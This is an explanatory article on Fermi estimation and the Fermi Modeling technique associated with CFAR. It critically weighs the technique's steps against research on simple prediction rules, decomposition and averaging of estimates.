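# Fermi Modeling and the Center for Applied Rationality

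## Fermi estimation, CFAR and where Fermi Modeling came from

Fermi Modeling is a procedure for thinking about a practical question by quickly building many small, rough formulas and comparing their results. Oliver Habryka, who later headed the team that runs the discussion site LessWrong, developed most of it. Eli Tyre published instructions for it in *How To Fermi Model* (2020), four years after writing them. People associate the technique with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, but the documents only partly support that connection.

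Fermi Modeling is named after the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from factors that are easier to guess. The LessWrong page *Fermi Estimation* sets the target accuracy at about an order of magnitude, or within a factor of ten of the true value. A Fermi estimate produces a number, such as how many new cars Americans buy in a year. Fermi Modeling starts from a "how" or "what" question whose answer should change what somebody does, and it produces considerations and formulas that bear on the decision.

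One of Tyre's own examples is deciding which people to spend time helping or teaching. If he thinks of those people as teammates, he asks about personal compatibility and complementary skills. If he rephrases the question as "who do I invest in?", he can borrow from finance and consider the size of the investment, the time until it pays off, and the probability that it pays off. Tyre writes that he would not have considered these factors by default. The rephrasing gives him a better list of things to estimate, though he has not yet estimated any of them.

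### The classic estimate

The physicist Enrico Fermi gave the best-known demonstration of the method at the Trinity nuclear test in 1945. He dropped pieces of paper as the blast wave passed and used their movement to estimate the bomb's yield at about 10 kilotons of TNT, compared with a true figure of about 20.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, posted a guide to Fermi estimation on LessWrong on 11 April 2013. His main advice is to split the problem into quantities that are easier to guess. For the number of piano tuners in a city, these are its population, the share of households with a piano and how often a piano needs tuning.

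When Muehlhauser can't guess a factor even roughly, he sets a lower and an upper bound and takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product. His example is how long an average 15-year-old watches television each day, which he felt sure was between 2 and 400 minutes. The ordinary average of the bounds is 201 minutes, about 100 times the lower bound. The geometric mean is √(2 × 400), or about 28 minutes, which is about 14 times the lower bound and one fourteenth of the upper, so if the true value is within the bounds, the guess is off by a factor of about 14 at most. For mental arithmetic, he averages the leading digits and the exponents separately, so 2 × 10⁰ and 4 × 10² give 3 × 10¹, or 30.

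The last step is a sanity check, in which the estimator compares the answer with something they already know. Muehlhauser's estimate of annual new passenger car sales in the United States shows why this matters. He tried two models, and the first failed badly. It started with car dealerships, and he set bounds for four factors.

| Factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars sold per dealership per month | 5 | 50 | 15 |
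| Dealerships per city of 10,000 or more people | 2 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Such cities per county | 10 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Counties in the United States | 300 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

Multiplying these figures together, and by 12 months, gives just over a billion cars a year. Muehlhauser immediately rejected this estimate because about 300 million Americans could not be buying a billion new cars a year.

That check showed that the model was wrong, but not where. A reader found the error by checking an intermediate product. With 300 cities in each of 2,500 counties, the country would have 750,000 cities of at least 10,000 people, and so at least 7.5 billion inhabitants. The number of counties was close to the truth, so the error had to be in the number of cities per county. The reader estimated that this number was closer to one, then looked up a random county (Bartow County, Georgia, with about 100,000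 people) and found only one city of at least 10,000. With 1 in place of 300, the model gives about 3.4 million cars.

Muehlhauser's lower bound for that factor had been 10, so his range excluded the reader's figure. Taking the geometric mean of two bounds helps only if the true value lies between them. Finding the error required no new data, because Muehlhauser already knew the country's population and only had to compare it with what his factors implied.

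Muehlhauser's second model started from the US population. He guessed that a third of 300 million Americans own a car and that a quarter of those owners bought a new one in the past five years. That works out to one owner in twenty each year, or 5 million cars a year. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2009 was about 5.5 million. He had preferred this model before calculating anything, because he knew roughly how many Americans there are but had no idea how many dealerships there are.

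So classic estimation already makes some use of several models. But both of Muehlhauser's models estimated the same quantity, which he could look up afterwards. One of Tyre's sample questions, "How can I make more friends?", has no official figure to check the answer against, so someone using Fermi Modeling on it has to judge the formulas in some other way.

### How errors combine

Muehlhauser promised in advance to publish all four of his worked estimates, however inaccurate they were. Besides car sales, he estimated deaths in passenger-jet crashes over twenty years at 6,000, but records he found later suggested about 14,600. He estimated New York State's yearly spending on schools at $50 billion, compared with about $53 billion, and the plays of one song on a music service at 250,000, compared with about 2 million. All four estimates were within a factor of ten. Four estimates by one person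 are a weak test, and the car estimate was that close only because he discarded his first answer.

The usual explanation for such results is that errors cancel. In the school estimate, for example, Muehlhauser assumed a state population of 30 million, when New York has about 20 million people, yet his total came out slightly low. His other guesses, for the share of residents in school and the cost per pupil, must together have been too low by somewhat more than the population was too high.

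Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, and each guess is typically off by a factor of 2, as likely too high as too low. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so we can count each error as one doubling up or down. Independent errors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their typical sum grows with the square root of their number. Four errors of one doubling each typically total √4 = 2 doublings, which puts the product off by a factor of 2² = 4. If all four guesses err in the same direction, the errors total four doublings and the product is off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16.

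Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the four errors have a correlation of one half, the same calculation gives √10 doublings, or a factor of about 9. *Modeling, Guesstimation, and Fermi Problems* (2024), a set of university course notes, gives the usual explanation that over- and underestimates tend to cancel, but correctly adds the condition "as long as there is no consistent bias." Having many factors doesn't help an optimist who guesses each one a little high.

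Even when some errors cancel, a product of four uncertain factors is less certain than any one of them. Splitting a problem helps when a direct guess at the whole would be even less accurate, which in this example means typically off by more than a factor of 4.

An estimator can track uncertainty by giving each factor a range. Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, does this for the number of ongoing armed conflicts that involve a state. He assumes that there are 200 to 400 countries, that 5 to 30 percent of them are unstable, and that most unstable countries have one conflict while a minority have two to four. Multiplying the low ends gives 10 conflicts, and multiplying the high ends gives 480. Sempere's program combines the ranges as probability distributions and returns a narrower range of 14 to 150, because the factors are seldom all low or all high at once.

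This arithmetic does not account for a formula with the wrong structure. Muehlhauser warns that an estimate of teenage deaths will fail if it assumes most are suicides, because most are accidents. He also warns against assuming that things scale linearly. Thirty motorcycles can carry thirty people down a highway at 60 miles an hour, but ten thousand motorcycles make a traffic jam. More careful guesses at the factors would not fix either mistake, but a second model based on a different idea of how the thing works might expose it.

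### CFAR and its use of estimates

CFAR began as the "Feynman Foundation", according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and was running short camps by 2012. According to CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, it then held about sixty events of four and a half days each over a decade, and it now calls its upcoming workshops pilots. Its website lists a price of $1,900 to $4,900, depending on income, which includes a 200-page paper handbook. The classes teach named techniques for planning, prediction and introspection, which participants apply to problems from their own lives.

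Fermi estimates were part of this practice early on. In 2013 CFAR advertised three workshops near San Francisco in *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*. The announcement includes quick calculations of the value of information, which help a person decide whether trying something new is worth the time, money or risk. CFAR also told applicants that the material had not yet gone through rigorous long-term studies. In a comment below the announcement, an attendee of that year's March workshop lists Fermi estimates among the skills that participants drill "day after day, week after week." The attendee, who slept badly, had used one to decide whether a late taxi home was worth the fare.

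A commenter on Muehlhauser's guide who worked for CFAR reported using Fermi estimates there several times a day and called them essential. The business examples were whether the organization could afford another employee, given how long a new person takes to become useful, and whether the fees on online payments cost more than the delays and risks of checks. Other examples came from private life, such as the tradeoff between rent and commuting time.

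These estimates serve decisions, so the line between estimating and Fermi Modeling is not perfectly sharp. But in each of them, the person already knows which quantities to compare. Someone weighing rent against a commute, for example, needs two numbers in the same unit. Tyre's instructions are for an earlier stage, when someone wants more friends or a better workshop but does not yet know what to count.

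### The record on Fermi Modeling

The main evidence on the technique's origin is a note that Tyre added to the top of his text in 2020. He explains that he wrote the text in 2016 in conjunction with two workshops he helped Habryka run. Habryka supplied the seed material and did most of the development, and Tyre gives him "upwards of 90% of the credit." There is little reason to doubt this account, since Tyre was one of the two people involved and plays down his own part.

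Tyre does not say who hosted the two workshops, where they took place or who attended. No 2016 CFAR timetable listing a class on Fermi Modeling has been found. Tyre does use CFAR's vocabulary, however. He tells readers who need more models to "do a resolve cycle", which means setting a timer for a few minutes and producing as many as possible before it rings, and he suggests that they "goal-factor" the resulting plans. Resolve Cycles and Goal Factoring are both classes on CFAR's sample schedule. One of his sample questions is "What do I make of CFAR?", so he evidently expected his readers to know the organization. This evidence places the technique among people familiar with CFAR's teaching, but it does not show that CFAR taught it.

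The contents lists of the 2021 edition of CFAR's handbook and the version that appeared on LessWrong in 2022 show no chapter on Fermi Modeling, though the chapter "Units of Exchange" recommends a book on Fermi estimation. The text could still mention Fermi Modeling in passing elsewhere. The lack of a chapter is also only limited evidence that workshops left the topic out, because CFAR warns that the handbook is not its workshop in book form. Duncan Sabien, a former employee, did most of the work of developing the handbook from worksheets and notes for participants, and the number of pages on a topic may not match the time spent on it at a workshop.

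As of December 2026, the sample schedule had no class on Fermi Modeling either. It did have classes on Reference Class Forecasting, which means predicting how something will go by looking at how similar things went, and on Multiple Hypothesis Testing. Like Fermi Modeling, the first uses broader categories and the second involves considering more than one idea. But CFAR revises its classes often, so a 2026 schedule is poor evidence about what it taught ten years earlier.

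One schedule from the right year does list a session called "Fermi Modeling". It is an attendee's schedule for EA Global (2016), a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Ozzie Gooen was the speaker, on the morning of 6 August, and had led a session on probabilistic decision-making the evening before. Sabien was also on the program, with an evening of Hamming Circles, another CFAR activity. Tyre's sample questions include what the program for EA Global should be, which suggests that he and Habryka had the conference in mind at some point. But the schedule doesn't connect Gooen's session to their workshops, and he may have meant something different by the name.

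When Tyre published the text, he was no longer "very compelled" by some of the arguments he had used to justify the technique, and he thought he could have explained some of the steps more clearly. A new version would probably have differed substantially in form and style, but he did not want to spend the time on one and judged the content useful enough to share as it was. He did not specify which arguments he meant. The 2016 text relies on two bodies of research, one on simple formulas that predict as well as experts do and the other on forecasters who do better by combining many points of view. In his note, Tyre did not retract either or say how far he still trusted them.

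## How the models are built

Tyre's steps 0 to 2.5 cover building the models, and step 3 covers comparing them. He suggests spending 15 minutes on a quick question and up to a whole day on an important decision, as long as there is time for at least three frames and the comparison.

### From a question to a list of frames

The starting question should be about something a person wants more or less of, because a formula needs an output that can rise or fall. "How can I make more friends?" is one example. Tyre also allows general assessments, such as how good an organization is.

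Next, the person rephrases the question in several ways. "How can I meet people I would like?" and "How can I get closer to people I already know?" are both close to the original, but only the first requires meeting anyone new. Tyre calls the effect "conceptual jitter" and accepts that the goal may shift a little.

The person then underlines the nouns and verbs and lists broader categories they belong to, which Tyre calls reference frames. For example, making friends is a kind of search procedure, and a friendship is a kind of relationship. He recommends listing 15 to 50 frames and using four to six of them. The obvious frames will probably come first, so with a long list the person is more likely to choose some that bring in factors they would otherwise miss.

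Tyre advises beginners to start with a frame other than the one that looks most useful. He had seen people build one model in their favorite frame and stop there because it seemed obviously correct, and he was prone to this himself. For the same reason, he has beginners set the original question aside while building and think about search procedures in general. He relates this advice to anchoring, the influence of a first idea on later ones, but offers no test of whether working in this order reduces it.

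### From factors to formulas

Within a frame, the person asks what makes a thing of that kind good. For a search procedure, Tyre names accuracy, pool size and speed. He wants only first-order factors, those that can change the result's order of magnitude. He advises against splitting these factors further until the person has tried the model in practice, because extra detail would make it look more precise than its rough inputs justify.

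The person combines the factors with simple arithmetic, multiplying them by default. For example, a search procedure's score is accuracy × pool size × speed. The person then checks the formula by setting each factor to zero and to a very large value. If the result makes no sense, they adjust or add terms. Someone who finds the notation hard can hold all factors but one constant, draw a graph, and work back to a formula. The person can also use standard formulas, such as the one for compound interest, because other people have already tested them.

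A beginner should need at most about six minutes per model, and two or three models per frame are usually enough. Four to six frames therefore produce 8 to 18 models and take up to 108 minutes. A 15-minute session that covers three frames allows only one quick model per frame. Anyone who runs out of ideas can forbid the factors they have already used, so that the next model uses different ones. Tyre insists on repeating the process for every frame because he thinks most of the method's value comes from building many models.

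### Two models of making friends

As an illustration, suppose that someone new to a city has time for either a large monthly meetup or a small weekly class. In the "search procedure" frame, the main factors are how many people they meet and how many of those people suit them:

M1 = people met × share who are good matches

Counting the people someone meets over a fixed period, such as a year, removes speed as a separate factor. M1 correctly predicts that a person who meets nobody, or nobody they like, makes no friends. But it sets no upper limit on the number of friends. If one person in ten is a good match, M1 predicts that meeting a million people would bring 100,000 friends. It counts all the good matches a person meets, but nobody has time to befriend that many people.

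The "relationship" frame brings in time:

M2 = people met × (hours with each ÷ hours a friendship needs, at most 1)

The fraction stops at 1 because someone who spends twice the necessary hours with a person still gains only one friend.

M2 handles a huge number of acquaintances better, provided that the check accounts for limited hours. Let N be the number of people met, H the hours a friendship needs, and T the total hours available, divided evenly. Each person then gets T/N hours. If that is at least H, the fraction is 1 and M2 = N. Otherwise, M2 = N × (T/N) ÷ H = T/H. The number of friends can therefore never exceed T/H, however many people someone meets. But if the hours with each person stayed fixed while N grew, M2 would grow without limit, so changing one factor at a time can mislead when the factors depend on each other.

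M2 has other faults. It adds up tiny fractions of friendships, so someone who spent one minute with each of thousands of people would still score T/H, and it ignores whether the people like each other. M1 tends to favor the large meetup, while M2 tends to favor the small class, where the same people meet every week. A strict ban on M1's factors would also have ruled out M2, since both count people met. It might have led to a model that multiplies the number of old acquaintances by the chance that each accepts an invitation. Neither the meetup nor the class matters in that model.

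One of Tyre's sample formulas also fails the check. He scores a social gathering as the quality of connections × the number of people ÷ the number of connections. If quality and attendance stay fixed while the number of connections falls toward zero, the score rises without limit, so a gathering where almost nobody connects would score highest.

### The evidence for short formulas

Tyre justifies short formulas by citing research that compares simple rules with expert judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early studies in a 1954 book. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the professionals' or better.

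In one of these studies, 14 counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes to an hour and had several test results and a personal questionnaire. The statistical rule used only high school rank and one aptitude test. Eleven counselors were less accurate than the rule, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counselors who knew the rule's prediction still tended to do worse than the rule alone, though this result was only borderline significant.

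In another study, Ernest Burgess used a rule that was closer to a workshop formula. For 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons, he counted how many of 21 factors pointed toward success or failure. When this count predicted failure, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly more accurate when predicting success, at 85 and 80 percent compared with 76 percent for the count, but they could also set aside doubtful cases.

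Later reviews mostly support Meehl, although the average advantage of formal rules is modest. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* examined 136 comparisons and described formal rules as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average gain in accuracy at about 10 percent, with a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 percent of studies. A more recent review of 41 medical studies, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reports that clinicians separated patients with different outcomes about as well as statistical models did, and sometimes better. But it rated 39 of those studies as having a high risk of bias, so it is weak grounds for rejecting the older result.

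Most statistical rules in this literature use weights that researchers fitted to past cases, and a person at a workshop has no such data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported how well rules predict without fitted weights. He and Bernard Corrigan took data from several earlier studies and gave every variable the same weight. They also generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against the outcome. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

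| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

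Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights in three of the four comparisons. (The judges' figure of 0.19 covers only 23 of the 111 students.) Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and need about 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal ones. The exact weights also matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated variables with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

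His account of why crude rules work supports Tyre's division of labor. People are good at choosing which variables to look at and bad at combining them. For instance, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, and their overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time. The separate features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

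Dawes's rules add variables together, whereas Tyre's multiply them by default. Dawes first rescales the variables to a common spread, and he calls it "nonsensical" to weight scores such as grades and test results equally without doing so. Multiplication avoids this problem, since switching from hours to minutes multiplies every plan's score by 60 and leaves the plans' order unchanged. But one bad guess can throw off the whole result. If someone puts the share of good matches at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, M1 falls to a tenth of its proper value, even if the guess about the number of people met is exactly right.

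Dawes mentions one simple ratio that worked well. Forty-three loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 44.4 firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 correctly. Dawes reported the ratio's result in a footnote after the firms' fates were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

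### The marriage formula

As an example of a powerful short formula, Tyre divides how often a couple makes love by how often they fight. He writes that this predicts the length of a marriage about as well as experienced couples counselors do, and he cites psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. But Kahneman subtracts the frequency of quarrels from the frequency of lovemaking, and says the formula predicts marital stability. Dawes, whose work Kahneman was summarizing, also subtracts, but he predicts how happy people said they were. Neither compares the formula with counselors.

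The data are also more limited than Tyre's summary suggests. In the original group of 42 couples, only 2 of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The frequency of sex minus the frequency of arguments correlated with happiness at 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was higher because those people rated their happiness after weeks of keeping count. One of them decided to divorce after seeing the record.

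Either division or subtraction shows whether a couple makes love more often than it fights, which is all that the comparison of 42 couples required. But the two methods can rank couples' happiness differently. A couple who make love once a month and fight once a year have a ratio of 12 and a difference of 11 a year. A couple who make love 12 times a month and fight 4 times a month have a ratio of 3 and a difference of 96 a year. If a couple never fights, the ratio is infinite, so Tyre's version fails his own check at the extremes.

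### Formulas that nobody scores

Researchers could choose among these rules, or reject them, because they knew how the students, parolees and firms turned out. A person who builds M1 and M2 usually makes one choice and never learns how the other plan would have turned out. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result depends on a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and judging predictions by their average success. A single decision about one's social life, based on guessed inputs, does not fit these conditions well.

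Guessed inputs can still be useful. In 1955 Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews so that interviewers rated each recruit on six traits, one at a time, and a formula added the scores. After several hundred interviews, the sums predicted commanders' later evaluations much better than the old system's overall impressions had. But those interviewers asked factual questions about each recruit's past, and the army checked the result. Someone guessing what share of strangers at a meetup will suit them has little evidence, and their enthusiasm for the meetup can raise their guess for every factor.

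Dawes recommended crude rules even where nobody can measure the outcome, and one of his examples resembles Fermi Modeling. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers to name what mattered, and they named three factors: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each factor, and the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The result therefore came mostly from naming the factors and rating them separately, which supports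 Tyre's lists of factors more than his arithmetic.

### When splitting an estimate helps

Even if a formula contains the right factors, guessing each one and multiplying may be less accurate than guessing the answer directly. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) with 280 people and ten quantities. Some people guessed each quantity directly, while others guessed the parts of a ready-made breakdown. The researchers measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the larger of the guess and the true value divided by the smaller, so a perfect guess scores 1.

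Splitting helped greatly with some very large numbers. For yearly car accidents in the United States, it cut the typical error ratio from 93 to 1.9, and for the world's wheat harvest from 46 to 6.9. It improved the guesses for five of the six quantities in the millions or more, though the gains for athletic shoes and men's pants were not statistically significant. For the circulation of *TV Guide*, splitting made the guesses slightly worse.

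Among the four smaller quantities, splitting improved only the estimate of a half-dollar coin's circumference. The error ratio for bank failures in 1993 rose from 10 to 20, and the ratio for yearly immigrants from Argentina rose from 4.9 to 47. The breakdown for immigrants included the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about 2, and the parts were no easier to guess than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only when the target is both very uncertain and extreme, and when people can guess the parts better than the whole.

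This evidence is a problem for Fermi Modeling. The number of friends someone makes in a year is small and familiar, so a direct guess may well be more accurate than M1 or M2. Tyre's advice not to split factors further looks sound, but the same reasoning applies to the first split. His best defense is that the formulas draw attention to factors such as hours per person, which a direct guess would not reveal. The experiment did not test that benefit, and its participants did not build their own breakdowns.

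### What the formulas express

A commenter on Tyre's post questions whether the formulas have much numerical meaning, calling them "wrong" as relationships between real quantities and "quality of connections" artificial. The commenter thinks people can mostly trust only how a formula behaves at the extremes. Multiplying the factors means that every one is necessary, because a zero anywhere makes the result zero, while adding them means that any one can be sufficient. The commenter allows that a formula may also capture how fast the result grows, but doubts that people without practice would think about this.

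This objection works well against ratings such as "quality", which have no natural unit. It works less well against M1, because multiplying the number of people met by the share who are good matches gives exactly the number of good matches met. The mistake is to then treat that number as a number of friends. But if the commenter is right about most workshop formulas, those formulas can't settle the choice between the meetup and the class, because neither plan sets a necessary factor to zero. They would serve as checklists that could rule out a plan in which the person never sees anybody twice.

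The commenter also wants at least three examples, as different as possible, to come before the models. Tyre makes examples an optional step after the first models. He suggests asking how real cases fare on each factor and how to improve them, then looking for counterexamples. In the friendship case, the commenter's order seems better. Someone who first recalled how they became close to a colleague, a flatmate and a teammate would probably notice, before writing M1, that they had spent long hours with each. They would also need to recall people they liked but never saw again, because a list of existing friends contains only the successes.

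## How the models are compared and combined

In step 3 the person applies all the models to the original question. Tyre expects some models to turn out irrelevant, but he wants people to consider each one before dropping it. He offers four ways to reach a decision. The person can see which action most models support, adjust the factors of an actual plan, design an ideal plan for each model and look for overlap, or build a scoring system that combines everything into one number.

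The choice between the meetup and the class shows how these methods differ. Suppose the meetup happens twelve times a year and leaves time for eight half-hour conversations, always with new people. Suppose also that the class meets for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, always with the same 12 people. A friendship needs 50 hours in either case. M1 multiplies the number of people met by the share who are good matches. M2 multiplies the number of people met by the fraction of the 50 hours each person gets.

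| | Meetup | Class |
|---|---|---|
| People met in a year | 96 | 12 |
| Share who are good matches | 5% | 10% |
| Hours with each person | 0.5 | 45 |
| M1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| M2 | 0.96 | 10.8 |

### Votes, adjustments and scores

The two models tie in a vote, since M1 favors the meetup and M2 favors the class. A vote also ignores the margins, which are 4 to 1 in M1 and about 11 to 1 in M2. Voting makes sense if the models deserve equal trust and don't repeat each other. Someone who wrote two more formulas like M1 would break the tie in favor of the meetup without learning anything new.

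Adjusting the factors of a plan shows which changes would help. Meeting twice as many people at the meetup would double M1, and talking to each for twice as long would double M2. But the meetup allows only 48 hours of conversation a year, so doubling each conversation to an hour would halve the number of people met, reducing M1 to 2.4 and leaving M2 at 0.96. The method works well only if the person keeps track of how a change in one factor affects the others.

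The ideal plan under M1 is to meet a huge number of well-matched people. Under M2, it is to spend 50 hours with each of as many people as possible. These plans overlap if the person meets people briefly and then goes back to the ones they like. For example, they could spend 10 hours talking to 20 people at the meetup, expect to find one good match, and spend the other 38 hours with that person. Looking for overlap can produce a new plan like this one, but it doesn't help much when moving toward one ideal always means moving away from the other.

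Tyre presents a scoring system as a way to take "subjective analysis" out of the decision, but the person still guesses the inputs and chooses how to combine the scores. Adding scores that have different units is risky. Suppose someone replaces M2 with the total time spent with people, counting an hour in the class as an hour with each of the 12 classmates. That gives 48 hours for the meetup and 540 for the class. Adding M1 gives 52.8 and 541.2, so the class scores higher. If the same time is measured in weeks, the totals are about 5.1 and 4.4, and the meetup scores higher.

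Rescaling the scores to a common spread, as Dawes did, removes the problem with units. But with only two plans, the winner then leads by the same margin in every model, which brings back the tie. Multiplying M1 by M2 also avoids the problem with units and favors the class by 13.0 to 4.6. But the product double-counts the number of people met, which unfairly favors the meetup.

### Fitting the models together

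M1 and M2 each leave out something that the other includes. If a friendship needs both a good match and enough time, the person can join them:

Friends = people met × share who are good matches × share of the needed hours

This gives 96 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.048 for the meetup and 12 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 1.08 for the class, so the class scores more than 20 times as high. The plan of meeting 20 people and going back to one of them scores 0.77, about 16 times as high as attending the meetup in the ordinary way. This improvement would not show up in the separate models, because the new plan lowers M1 from 4.8 to 1 and leaves M2 at 0.96.

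The class still scores higher than the meetup under a fairly harsh change in the assumptions. An hour in a room with 12 people is worth less than an hour of conversation with one of them. If it counts as only a twelfth of an hour with each, the class scores 0.09, nearly twice the meetup's score. But the formula assumes that 45 hours bring someone 90 percent of the way to a friendship. If anything less than 50 hours counts for nothing, neither plan produces a friend, though meeting a classmate for coffee a few times after class could make up the difference.

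The commenter who doubted the numerical meaning of Tyre's formulas also objects to treating the models as "independent black boxes" and polling them. The commenter would instead work out which parts of each model apply to the original question and how they fit together. Some models share a part, such as the number of people met in M1 and M2. Others lack a part that another model can supply. For example, a finance formula requires a discount rate (how much less a later benefit is worth than an immediate one), which the rest of the problem may determine.

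This objection is right in the friendship example, where the vote was tied only because the person had not yet asked how numbers and time interact.

But a unified model requires knowledge that people often lack. Tyre, for example, viewed the question of whom to spend time teaching both as an investment and as a choice of teammates. Poor compatibility with a student might lower the chance that the investment succeeds, delay its benefit, or matter for separate reasons. Someone who doesn't know which would have to guess, and a unified model would hide that guess. The commenter accepts this limit, calling the unified model an ideal to strive toward and warning against picking one for its own sake. Until the person learns more, comparing separate models is a reasonable fallback.

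### When averaging helps

Averaging is clearly justified when several models estimate the same quantity. Another commenter on Tyre's post once had to predict how long a product would take to reach the market, without access to data on similar products. The commenter averaged figures from three other reference classes. Each figure was an estimate of the time to launch, so their average was too.

Suppose there are *k* such estimates. Each is unbiased, meaning that it is not too high or too low on average, and each has the same error variance *s*². If the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is:

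*s*² × [1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × *r*]

The 1/*k* term shrinks as the person adds estimates, but the other term approaches *r*. The square root of the bracket gives the typical error as a fraction of *s*, the typical error of a single estimate.

| Correlation of errors | Four estimates | Unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

One person's models draw on the same memories, hopes and misconceptions, so their errors will rarely be close to independent. If the errors have a correlation of one half, going from 4 models to 18 only lowers the typical error from 0.79 to 0.73. Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the models share.

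If the joined formula is right, M1 and M2 are both too high for both plans, because each omits a condition that the other includes. Their average is then also too high, since it can't be lower than the smaller of the two estimates. For the meetup, the average is 2.88 friends, compared with 0.048 from the joined formula.

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) explains when averaging two estimates improves on the first. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either guess. A second guess on the other side of the truth can be almost three times as far off as the first and still improve the average, but one on the same side has to be more accurate than the first. This gives some support to Tyre's advice to build models that look inferior, as long as they go wrong in a different direction.

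### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tyre's argument for using many models comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts and checked them against what happened. He used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many, and found that the foxes' forecasts were more accurate.

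Tetlock compared experts who already thought in different ways, so the foxes may have been more accurate partly because they were more cautious or more willing to change their minds. He did not test whether an afternoon of writing formulas in five frames would make a hedgehog forecast like a fox.

Tetlock told the forecaster Nate Silver that foxes can often do in their heads what would otherwise take a group of hedgehogs. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this idea by asking people to answer the same question twice and averaging each person's two answers.

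### Asking oneself twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. They asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked some people to guess again immediately and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports the mean squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

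| | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one, even though the second guess was worse than the first. Its typical error was about 4 percent lower than that of the first guess when the second was made immediately, and 9 percent lower when it was made three weeks later. These figures imply that the errors of the two guesses, including any shared bias, had a correlation of about 0.7 for the immediate guesses and 0.55 for the delayed ones. The guesses therefore still shared much of their error after three weeks, and a Fermi Modeling session usually lasts less than a day.

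Steegen and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with Belgian students. The average again beat both guesses in each condition. The final samples were 471 people for the immediate guess and 140 for the delayed one (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2015, *Corrigendum*).

Fermi Modeling involves more than repeating a guess, since each frame should bring in different knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig tried to produce this effect directly. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, then told half of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again from this new perspective. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for students who just guessed again. Averaging one student's guess with another's reduced it by 7.1 percent.

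In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalyzed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain across the questions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20 percent of the time, and these repeats counted as zero gain, which pulled many of the medians to zero. Students given the instructions almost never repeated an answer. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years from a starting error of about 131 years.

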